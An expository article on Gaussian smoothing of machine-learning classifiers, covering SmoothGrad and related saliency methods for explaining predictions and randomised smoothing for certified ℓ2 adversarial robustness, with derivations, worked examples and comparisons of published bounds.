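# Gaussian Smoothing of Machine Learning Models: Averaging over Noise for Explanations and for Certified Robustness

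## What it means to average a model over Gaussian noise

Gaussian smoothing of a machine learning model means averaging the model's output, or the gradient of that output, over many copies of an input that differ only by random noise from a normal distribution. Trained models, especially neural networks, can give very different results for two inputs that a person cannot tell apart, but the average changes more gradually from one input to the next. Researchers have used smoothing since 2017 to explain individual predictions, starting with a method called SmoothGrad. Since 2018 they have also used it, under the name randomised smoothing, to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a prediction.

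### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a function f from R^d to R^k that takes a vector of d numbers and returns a score for each of k classes. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so a 32 by 32 photograph from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset is a vector of 3,072 numbers, and an image from the much larger ImageNet dataset, at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, is a vector of 150,528. A neural network first computes raw scores, called logits, which can be any real numbers. A final step, usually the softmax function, turns them into non-negative scores that sum to 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

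The input gradient of a class score is the vector of its d partial derivatives. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the score rises as the i-th input number rises, with all other inputs and the network's weights held fixed. Gradients can serve as explanations because a large entry marks a pixel to which the score is sensitive, but attackers can use them too. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, describe an early gradient-based attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) with respect to the input, then moves every input number by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

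An attack succeeds when it finds an adversarial example, an x′ close to x that the model puts in a different class. The difference δ = x′ − x is an adversarial perturbation. For Gaussian noise, the natural measure of closeness is the ℓ2 norm of δ, its Euclidean length ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) consider images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

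### The soft average and the hard vote

The base model is f, the trained model as it stands before any averaging. The noise ε comes from the distribution N(0, σ²I), which means that each of its d entries is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The number σ is the noise level. Soft smoothing averages the base model's scores:

g(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I),

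where E stands for the expected value over the noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a weighted average of f over the surroundings of x, with weights that follow a Gaussian centred on x. Hard smoothing discards the scores and keeps only the predicted class for each noisy copy. The smoothed score of a class is then the probability that the base model picks that class for x + ε, and the most probable class is the prediction. Its probability is the top-class probability, p_A. In both versions g is the smoothed model.

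Hard smoothing is the soft formula applied to a base model that outputs 1 for its chosen class and 0 for every other class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) defines the two this way, with either softmax or "hardmax" as the last step of the network. The two methods can still choose different classes. Suppose 60% of the noisy copies of an image score 0.51 for cat and 0.49 for dog, while the other 40% score 0.01 for cat and 0.99 for dog. Hard smoothing chooses cat, because cat has the higher score in 60% of the copies. But cat's average score is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.31, so soft smoothing chooses dog, which averages 0.69.

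Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a neural network, because the function is too complicated to integrate over all possible noise. Monte Carlo sampling estimates them by drawing n noise vectors, running the base model on the n noisy copies of the input, and averaging the scores or counting the votes. The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to make a quick ImageNet prediction and 100,000 to certify one. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, found that the vote share took around 10,000 copies per input to stabilize for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. Sampling also works for gradients, and Kaur and colleagues averaged the input gradients of a logit over 20 noisy copies.

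### A jump becomes a slope

The effect of the averaging is easiest to see when the input is a single number x and the base model is a step: f(x) = 0 for x below 0, and f(x) = 1 from 0 upwards. The gradient of f is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it does not exist. With noise, f(x + ε) equals 1 exactly when ε ≥ −x. Since ε is σ times a standard normal variable Z, the average is the probability that Z ≥ −x/σ, and because the bell curve is symmetric this equals the probability that Z ≤ x/σ. The standard normal distribution function, Φ, gives that probability:

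Φ(t) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−s²/2) ds, integrated from −∞ to t.

So the smoothed model is g(x) = Φ(x/σ). Its values near the boundary, for two noise levels, are:

| x | f(x) | g(x) at σ = 0.25 | g(x) at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Smoothing replaces the jump with a gradual rise whose width is proportional to σ. Between −σ and σ, g rises from 0.16 to 0.84. It is steepest at the boundary, where its derivative is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. Quadrupling σ therefore divides the maximum slope by four, and as σ approaches 0, the jump returns.

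The inverse function Φ⁻¹ takes a probability p and returns the t for which Φ(t) = p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, and the value grows without limit as p approaches 1. For the step function, this gives the distance to the boundary, x = σΦ⁻¹(g(x)). This distance can't be computed from the base model's own output, which is only 0 or 1. If 99% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.25 fall in class 1, the boundary is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58 away.

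The same calculation works in any number of dimensions, as long as the boundary is flat. Cohen and colleagues do it for a two-class linear classifier, which predicts by the sign of w·x + b. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the prediction, and that component is again normal with standard deviation σ, so the vote share is Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance from the input to the boundary. They also show that the smoothed classifier makes the same prediction as the base classifier at every input, although the scores differ.

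However, averaging can erase a small region of one class surrounded by another. Let f be 1 on an interval of width w centred at 0, and 0 everywhere else. At the centre, the average is 2Φ(w/(2σ)) − 1, which is 0.16 for w = 0.1 and σ = 0.25. The smoothed model therefore predicts class 0 there, while the base model predicts class 1. The smoothed model predicts class 1 at the centre only if the interval is wider than about 1.35σ.

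### Why "local" misleads in high dimension

Adding Gaussian noise ε to an image x typically moves it a distance close to σ√d, because the squared length of ε is a sum of d squares, each equal to σ² on average. For a 224 by 224 colour image at σ = 0.25, that distance is 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97. Smoothing is usually described in terms of neighbourhoods, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) describes the noise as a distribution "concentrated near that input". This description is fair in one dimension, where about 68% of draws land within σ of x, but it is misleading for images.

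The draws stay close to that distance. The standard deviation of the length stays near σ/√2, here about 0.18, however large d becomes. *Persistent Classification* (2024) shows that the probability that the length differs from σ√d by more than a margin m is at most 2exp(−m²/16), which does not depend on d. This bound is safe for noise levels up to 1, which covers ordinary image work. The noisy copies therefore lie in a thin shell around x, with practically none closer to x. By the exact formula for the length of a Gaussian vector, the chance that one draw lands within distance 1 of the image is below 1 in 10^266,000.

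Certified radii, the distances within which the smoothed model's prediction provably stays the same, are far smaller than the radius of the shell. Cohen and colleagues report certified radii of 0.5 to 3 on ImageNet. Running the base model only on images about 97 away from x thus supports a claim about the smoothed model's behavior within a distance of about 1 from x.

The noise vector's length of 97 is spread over 150,528 perpendicular directions, and along any one of them the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25. A flat boundary 0.58 from x therefore cuts off 1% of the shell, although the shell is about 167 times further away. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to compare dimensions. A linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has its nearest error at distance 0.23 in any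 number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the typical noise vector has length 0.17, which is shorter than that distance. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, it has length 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the error. The paper also tested neural networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the nearest errors that an attack could find were roughly as far away as they would be if the boundary were flat.

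The same geometry makes random noise a poor way to find adversarial examples, so a model can keep its prediction on nearly every noisy copy of an image and still fail against an attacker. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports an attack on ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, that succeeded on 94.2% of the images. Each of those images was then given 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the successful attack and drawn uniformly from a ball instead of from a Gaussian. Only 2.5% of the images changed class under any of the 2,000. A random vector ten times as long as the attack typically has a component along the attack's direction of 10/388, or about a fortieth, of the attack's length, which is far too short to cross a flat boundary. That even 2.5% changed suggests that some boundaries curve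 or are closer than the attack had found.

### A description of the base model, or a replacement for it

A vote share of 99% is calculated the same way whether it describes the base model or is the output of a new model meant to replace it.

Han and colleagues use averaging to describe the base model. They define average-case robustness as the probability that the base model keeps its prediction under noise. In their example, two inputs both have an adversarial example nearby, but 99% of the neighbouring points keep the correct class around one input and only 1% around the other. Both inputs count as not robust in a worst-case test, but their average-case robustness differs. Han and colleagues recommend the average-case measure for understanding and debugging models, not for making them more robust. SmoothGrad also describes the base model, since its averaged gradients are meant to explain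 what that model did.

Randomised smoothing aims to replace the base model. Anderson and colleagues describe a proposal to replace the classifier, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still introduces the method as one that "replaces the deterministic classifier with a noise-averaged one". The guarantee therefore applies only to the smoothed model g. Anyone who wants the protection has to deploy g, which requires many runs of f for every prediction, and f on its own remains as vulnerable to attack as before. The two models can also disagree. Leaving out the small island in the one-dimensional example improves a replacement if the island was a mistake of the base model, but it makes a description of the base model wrong at that point.

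The purpose of smoothing also determines whether the base model can be retrained first. Cohen and colleagues observe that at moderately high noise levels the distributions of natural and noisy images hardly overlap, so a network trained only on clean images need not classify noisy ones correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that such a network's predictions can fluctuate substantially under noise, and that the share of inputs with a useful guarantee drops sharply. The standard remedy is to train the base model on noisy images. In principle, this is no drawback when the smoothed model will replace the base model, because only the smoothed model has to perform well. But someone who wants to explain a model already in use can't retrain it, since the explanation would then be of a different model. They have to average the existing model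 over inputs unlike those it was trained on, and then ask how far what they learn from the average also holds for the model itself, a property called fidelity.

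## Averaging gradients to explain a prediction (SmoothGrad, 2017)

Before 2017, a common way to explain an image classifier's prediction was to compute the input gradient once, at the image itself, and treat the pixels with the largest entries as the important ones. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) argued for this method by starting with a linear model. If a class has score S(x) = w·x + b, the size of the weight w_i shows how much pixel i matters to the score. A deep network's score is not linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. For colour images, the paper used the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour entries. The resulting attribution map, also called a saliency map or sensitivity map, takes a single backward pass to compute.

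Simonyan and colleagues expected the highlighted pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They used the maps to start a colour segmentation and drew a box around the result. Their network had learned only from image labels, without boxes, yet with five guesses allowed per image the error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is, but this doesn't show which pixels the network relied on, since a network may also use the background.

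The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches this reading and notes that such maps tend to be noisy. The Taylor argument gives no reason to expect clean maps, because it holds only close to the image, where the gradient stays roughly constant, and that region may be too small to matter.

### Why the maps look noisy

In a typical example from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), the map for a photograph of a gazelle has bright pixels scattered over the whole picture. The paper discusses three possible explanations.

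The network may base its decision on scattered pixels. If so, the map is correct, and cleaning it up hides which pixels the network uses. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this possibility in advance.

The score may also saturate. Suppose a feature raises the score from 0 to 1 as its strength goes from 0 to 1, and has no effect beyond that. At strength 3 the derivative is zero, although the score would fall to 0 without the feature. Integrated Gradients, an earlier method, deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one.

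SmoothGrad proposes that the gradient fluctuates sharply over changes in the input too small to matter. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z), so their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. The score of such a network is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet. Ordinary training does not push the gradient to vary smoothly.

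A one-dimensional function shows how large this effect can be. Let f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x). The function stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its derivative, 1 + 5 cos(500x), swings between −4 and 6, so a single gradient can have the wrong sign. Averaging the derivative over Gaussian noise multiplies the cosine term by exp(−(500σ)²/2), which only helps if the noise is wide compared with the ripple. At σ = 0.01 this factor is about 0.000004, and the average is 1 to four decimal places. At σ = 0.001 it is 0.88, and most of the swing remains.

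To look for such fluctuations in a real network, Smilkov and colleagues added a single noise vector with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image, then moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The two images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image between them correctly. For one pixel, they plotted the partial derivatives for its red, green and blue values as fractions of the largest entry in the whole gradient, so that negligible changes would not look large. All three derivatives changed substantially along the line.

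This is direct evidence that gradients can fluctuate between indistinguishable images, but it comes from one pixel on one path and does not show whether the fluctuations cause the speckle in the maps. The fluctuations are also real properties of the network, so calling them meaningless is a judgement about what an explanation should describe.

### The algorithm

If one gradient is unreliable, the average of many nearby ones may be better. Write M(x) for the gradient of the chosen class's score at the input x. SmoothGrad estimates the Gaussian average of M:

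M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε_i), summed over i = 1, …, n, with each ε_i drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the class to explain, normally the predicted one.
2. Choose the noise level σ as a percentage of the input range, the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values in the image.
3. Draw n independent noise vectors and add each one to a fresh copy of the original image.
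4. Run the network forwards and backwards on each noisy copy to get the gradient of the class score.
5. Average the n gradients, entry by entry.

SmoothGrad leaves the network's weights unchanged and takes n times as much computation as a raw gradient map. Later work proved and used the fact that the average is exactly the gradient of the soft-smoothed model.

Smilkov and colleagues found that the way gradients are turned into a picture considerably affects how the map looks. A few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map can come out almost black unless the values are capped (they used the 99th percentile). The sign of the gradient is useful on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are always white, because a positive entry means evidence for the class. On ImageNet, absolute values gave clearer pictures, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright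 ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. Some methods also multiply the map by the image. This sharpens the picture, but part of the sharpness may come from the image itself, and a pixel with the value 0 always gets 0 in the result, however much it matters to the prediction.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The experiments used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and a small convolutional network for MNIST. For Inception, noise of 10% to 20% of the input range gave the best balance between a clean map and one that kept the image's structure, though the best level varied by image. Using more than 50 samples made little visible difference to the maps. Averaging 50 samples reduces the random error in each pixel's score to about a seventh of that in a single noisy map.

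Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged that SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the raw gradient or Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. They also took pictures with two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog, and subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects better than the other methods.

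Training networks on noisy images also made the maps cleaner. This effect added to that of averaging, so the best maps came from using both. But retraining is not an option for explaining a network already in use.

Smilkov and colleagues tested none of this quantitatively. They considered measuring map quality an unsolved problem, because nobody knows the correct map for a real network, and relied on visual inspection, as earlier work had. They called their explanation of the noise a conjecture and offered an alternative, that random noise affects different textures differently. SmoothGrad's special benefit on uniform backgrounds would also fit that alternative.

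The recommended noise level raises a further doubt about the conjecture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 10% to 20% is ten to twenty times as strong as the noise in the path experiment. The noisy copies no longer look identical to the original, and a 224 by 224 colour image moves a distance of about 39 to 78. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, found that noise of this size lowers classification accuracy significantly, so many copies cross a decision boundary. They suggest that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from around the boundary, where the score is steepest. If so, some of the gradients used to explain the label "gazelle" come from noisy copies that the network would classify as something else.

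Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They expand M̂ in a Taylor series, obtain the raw gradient plus terms that contain higher derivatives and even powers of σ, and see no separate smoothing term. The series is correct for smooth functions, but the conclusion does not follow. The leading extra term is σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of M, which is negative at a peak of M and positive in a trough, so it smooths M by lowering peaks and filling troughs. The expansion also fits ReLU networks badly. Within a linear piece, all the higher derivatives of the raw score are zero, so by the series, averaging would change nothing, but it actually mixes the gradients of many pieces.

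### Squares, variances and paths

Researchers soon replaced the mean in the last step with other statistics. Squared SmoothGrad squares each gradient entry before averaging. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the released SmoothGrad code used this version by default, although the 2017 paper does not describe it. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) describes VarGrad, an analogue of SmoothGrad that takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean.

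The three statistics can rank the same pixels differently. Suppose there are only two noisy copies and three pixels:

| Pixel | Gradients in the two copies | SmoothGrad | Squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 and 4 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

SmoothGrad ranks pixel A last because its gradients cancel, while VarGrad ranks it first. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so squared SmoothGrad is VarGrad plus the square of ordinary SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient is small compared with the mean squared gradient. For these images, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad give nearly the same map.

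VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies, regardless of its average size. A linear model with weights 5 and 0.1 has the same gradient everywhere, so VarGrad gives both features a score of zero, although one matters fifty times as much as the other. Seo and colleagues show this more generally by deriving a series for VarGrad that contains no term in the gradient itself. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, both VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad beat the plain average. This is some evidence against the 2017 conjecture that rapid variation in the gradient is meaningless, since a map of meaningless variation should be useless.

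Papers also use the names inconsistently. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines squared SmoothGrad as the square of the average, which would give pixels A, B and C the scores 0, 1 and 9 and rank them as SmoothGrad does. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) adds versions that multiply the gradient by the input, with or without squaring. Sample sizes differ too. Hooker and colleagues averaged 15 noisy estimates, while *Debugging Tests* used 50 for VarGrad. A result reported only as "SmoothGrad" is therefore hard to reproduce. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies to state the assumptions behind their attribution maps.

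Noise averaging also works with explanations other than the raw gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad for any explanation method E as the average of E(x + ε_i) over the noise vectors. When E is Integrated Gradients, the method averages along the path from the baseline to address saturation, and over the noise to address fluctuation. Smilkov and colleagues found the combined maps more visually coherent than those of Integrated Gradients alone. The combination requires more computation. Hooker and colleagues used 25 points on each path and 15 noisy copies, so one map takes 25 × 15 = 375 gradients.

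### Noise on the weights

If SmoothGrad works because noisy copies of the image reach the decision boundary, moving the boundary should work as well as moving the image. Bykov and colleagues built NoiseGrad on this idea. It leaves the image unchanged and multiplies each weight by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. It then computes an attribution map for each altered network and averages the maps. Bykov and colleagues present the random factors as a fast approximation to Bayesian sampling, which draws many networks that are all plausible given the training data.

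The recommended noise level is the one at which the network loses about 5% of its advantage over guessing. For example, a ten-class network with 90% accuracy has an 80-point advantage over the 10% chance level, so the noise should lower its accuracy by 4 points, to 86%. FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the weights, at half the usual level for each, and averages over all the combinations.

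Bykov and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST digits pasted onto random CIFAR-10 photographs. The background is unrelated to the digit, so a good map should concentrate on the digit. Over 256 test images, the localisation score, where 1 is best, was 0.73 for the raw gradient, 0.83 for SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, and 0.84 for FusionGrad. The methods differed more in stability. A measure of how much the map changes when the input changes slightly fell from 0.076 with the raw gradient to 0.059 with SmoothGrad, 0.022 with NoiseGrad and 0.015 with FusionGrad.

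NoiseGrad departs further from the original network than SmoothGrad does, because it averages maps over altered copies of the network instead of altering only the input. A stable map may therefore reflect what these copies have in common and omit what is peculiar to the network in use.

### SmoothGrad in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses SmoothGrad both as a finishing step and as a baseline. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) study which regions of which training images influenced a given prediction. They take the gradient of an influence score with respect to a training image's pixels, then apply SmoothGrad to reduce noise in the resulting map. For photographs they use the 2017 settings of 10% noise and 50 copies, and for a test on CIFAR-10 they use 5% noise and 30 copies. In the CIFAR-10 test, they keep only the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's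 pixels and train the network for one more step on the masked image. This reduces the error on the test image more than keeping a random 20% does. They compare the smoothed maps only with random pixels, so the test does not show how much the smoothing contributes.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, try to get the benefit of averaging without sampling. In the backward pass, a ReLU lets the gradient through if its input z was positive and blocks it otherwise. If z varied locally like a normal variable with standard deviation σ, the ReLU would let the gradient through with probability Φ(z/σ), which is also the curve produced by smoothing a step function with Gaussian noise. They therefore replace the ReLU's on/off rule with a soft gate of this kind in the backward pass, which needs to be run only once, and leave the forward pass and the prediction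 unchanged.

On 1,000 ImageNet images and the network ResNet50, SmoothGrad reduced the maps' sensitivity to small input changes from 0.95 to 0.64, and the soft gates reduced it to 0.12. A score for how well the map concentrates on the right object, measured on mosaics of several images, was 0.63 for the raw gradient, 0.64 for SmoothGrad and 0.75 for the soft gates. SmoothGrad had clearly improved localisation on pasted digits, but the gain nearly disappeared on photographs. For the two other networks in the study, SmoothGrad had the best average on one of the five main measures, a correlation between attribution and effect on the output. When Satkiewicz and colleagues added noise averaging to the soft gates, the ResNet50 maps became worse on average, with sensitivity rising to 0.22 and the localisation score falling to 0.71.

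## Counting noisy votes to guarantee a prediction (2018 to 2019)

The second use of Gaussian averaging, to guarantee a prediction, followed a run of failed defences against adversarial examples. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes two of them. Some researchers had proposed model distillation, in which a network learns from another network's scores, and others soon broke it. Another group argued that adversarial examples would rarely work in the physical world, because even a slight camera movement rotates and rescales the picture, but a later attack produced examples that survive both changes. The main exception was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In 2018 its best version had not been broken, but nobody had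 proved that it would withstand future attacks. Failed attacks could not prove this, because an attack may be too weak to find an adversarial example that exists nearby.

Before smoothing, robustness could be proved only for small networks. Exact methods determine whether any perturbation of an input within a given radius changes the network's prediction. According to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (outputs of individual units), and even those networks needed a kind of training that limited what they could learn. Conservative methods either prove that no such perturbation exists or reach no conclusion. They work on larger networks, but most depend on the details of the network's layers, and none had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet. Smoothing avoids this difficulty because its proof is based on the noise,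 whose distribution is known exactly, and doesn't require analysing the network.

### A first bound, from differential privacy

Lecuyer and colleagues called their method PixelDP, after differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. A randomised algorithm A meets the standard with parameters β and γ if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

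P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^β P(A(d′) ∈ S) + γ.

When β and γ are small, changing one record barely changes the distribution of the output. PixelDP treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. It considers two images whose difference has an ℓ2 norm of at most L, instead of two databases that differ in one record.

The step from privacy to robustness is short. Suppose A adds noise to an image and returns the network's scores, which lie between 0 and 1. Integrating the inequality over all score thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the same inequality for average scores. Let s_A be the average score of the top class on the original image and s_B that of the runner-up. A perturbation of length up to L can lower the first to no less than (s_A − γ)/e^β, and it can raise the second to no more than e^β s_B + γ. The top class must therefore stay on top if

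s_A > e^(2β) s_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

This condition holds with certainty, even though γ resembles a failure probability in privacy research. Since no score exceeds 1, a rare failure can shift the average by at most γ.

For Gaussian noise added to the image, a known formula, valid for β up to 1, sets the noise level at σ = L√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β. Lecuyer and colleagues used β = 1 and γ = 0.05, so σ was about 2.5 times L, the perturbation length they built the network for. With only two classes, the top class then needs an average score above 0.90 for the prediction to be guaranteed at that length.

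Any computation on a differentially private output is still differentially private, so the layers after the noise need no analysis. The noise can therefore be added after an early layer instead of to the image, provided that the layers before it can amplify a perturbation only by a limited amount. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small auto-encoder, a network that reproduces its own input, with noise after its first layer. They placed it in front of an existing Inception v3 network and briefly retrained Inception. This was the first certified defence for a network of that size.

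They measured it by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least a given radius. This is a lower bound on the accuracy under any attack up to that radius, including attacks not yet invented. The undefended network classified 77.5% of the images correctly. The version built for L = 0.1 classified 68.3% correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.09 was 59%. A perturbation of that length could change a single pixel by 23 of the 255 brightness steps. A certificate typically required 300 noisy copies and took 42 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

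An application could also act only on certified predictions and pass the other cases to a person. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of the images had a certified radius of at least 0.05, and PixelDP classified 93.9% of those correctly.

### A larger radius from information theory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept the method and improved the bound. They counted the base model's votes instead of averaging its scores, and they compared distributions by the Rényi divergence. For distributions P and Q and an order a greater than 1, this is

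D_a(P‖Q) = (1/(a − 1)) log E[(P(z)/Q(z))^a], with z drawn from Q.

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as they move apart. The argument combines a lower limit on the divergence needed to change the winner with an upper limit on the divergence an attacker can cause.

Suppose the top class has vote share p_A and the runner-up has p_B. The cheapest way to change the winner is to bring these two classes to a tie. Li and colleagues show that any distribution with a different winner has a divergence from the original votes of at least

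−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = ((p_A^(1−a) + p_B^(1−a))/2)^(1/(1−a)).

M is a generalised mean of the two shares, and the lower limit rises as the shares move further apart. Moving the image by δ moves the centre of the Gaussian, and the divergence between the old and new Gaussians is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Passing samples from both Gaussians through the same base model cannot increase this divergence, so the prediction cannot change if a‖δ‖²/(2σ²) is below the lower limit for at least one order a. Solving for ‖δ‖ and choosing the order that makes it largest gives the certified radius.

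In simulations this radius was more than twice PixelDP's in the most common case, when the two vote shares are far apart. Li and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that penalises different outputs for an image and its noisy copy. On CIFAR-10 they certified 65.6% of the images against perturbations of 36 brightness steps (about 0.14 when pixels run from 0 to 1), compared with 58.7% for the best competing method, which trained a sequence of provably robust networks. Their accuracy on unperturbed images was also higher, at 80.5% compared with 68.8%.

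The accuracy Li and colleagues could guarantee was still well below the accuracy they measured under actual attacks. They thought the bound might be loose or stronger attacks might exist. Cohen and colleagues soon proved that the bound was loose, and Li and colleagues acknowledge this in a later version of their paper.

### The exact radius

Cohen and colleagues' theorem uses the same vote shares as Li and colleagues' bound. If the base model returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B, the smoothed model predicts A at x + δ for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

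R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), so the radius becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

For a fixed perturbation δ, the two-class proof identifies the most fragile base model among all those that give A a share p_A of the noisy votes around x.

1. Noisy copies of the original image follow N(x, σ²I), and noisy copies of the perturbed image follow N(x + δ, σ²I). At any point z, the second density divided by the first is exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance.
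2. The most fragile base model labels as A a region that holds a share p_A of the first Gaussian and as little as possible of the second. It therefore fills the region with the points where the ratio is lowest. These form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
3. No other region does worse. A different region with the same share p_A leaves out part of the half-space and makes up for it with points beyond the boundary. Those points have higher ratios, so the region's share of the second Gaussian can only rise. This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart.
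4. As with any flat boundary, the half-space has share p_A when its boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
5. Moving the image by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖. The share of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified radius is thus the distance to a flat boundary that would produce the observed votes. For a linear classifier, this is the true distance. For any other base model, by the theorem, the smoothed model's boundary is at least that far away. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce A's share of the votes to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.8 can reduce it to 37%.

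With more than two classes, the most fragile base model has two parallel boundaries. It assigns the half-space on the side the attacker moves towards to the runner-up, the half-space on the opposite side to A, and the slab between them to the other classes. As the image moves, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two are equal when ‖δ‖ reaches R. Other researchers later proved the theorem differently, by bounding how fast Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score can change.

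To compare the three bounds, Cohen and colleagues rewrote the earlier two in terms of vote shares. With two classes and σ = 0.5, the formulas give these certified radii:

| Vote share of the top class | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

The differential-privacy radius hardly grows with the vote share because its noise formula requires β ≤ 1, and it stays below 0.57σ even when the votes are unanimous. The other two radii grow without limit as the vote share approaches 1.

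### Tight for an unknown base model

Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight because nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base model, such as the half-space model from the proof, has exactly the observed shares but leads to a different smoothed prediction. The perturbations that the vote shares guarantee won't change the prediction therefore form exactly a ball in the ℓ2 norm, which is why Gaussian noise suits that norm.

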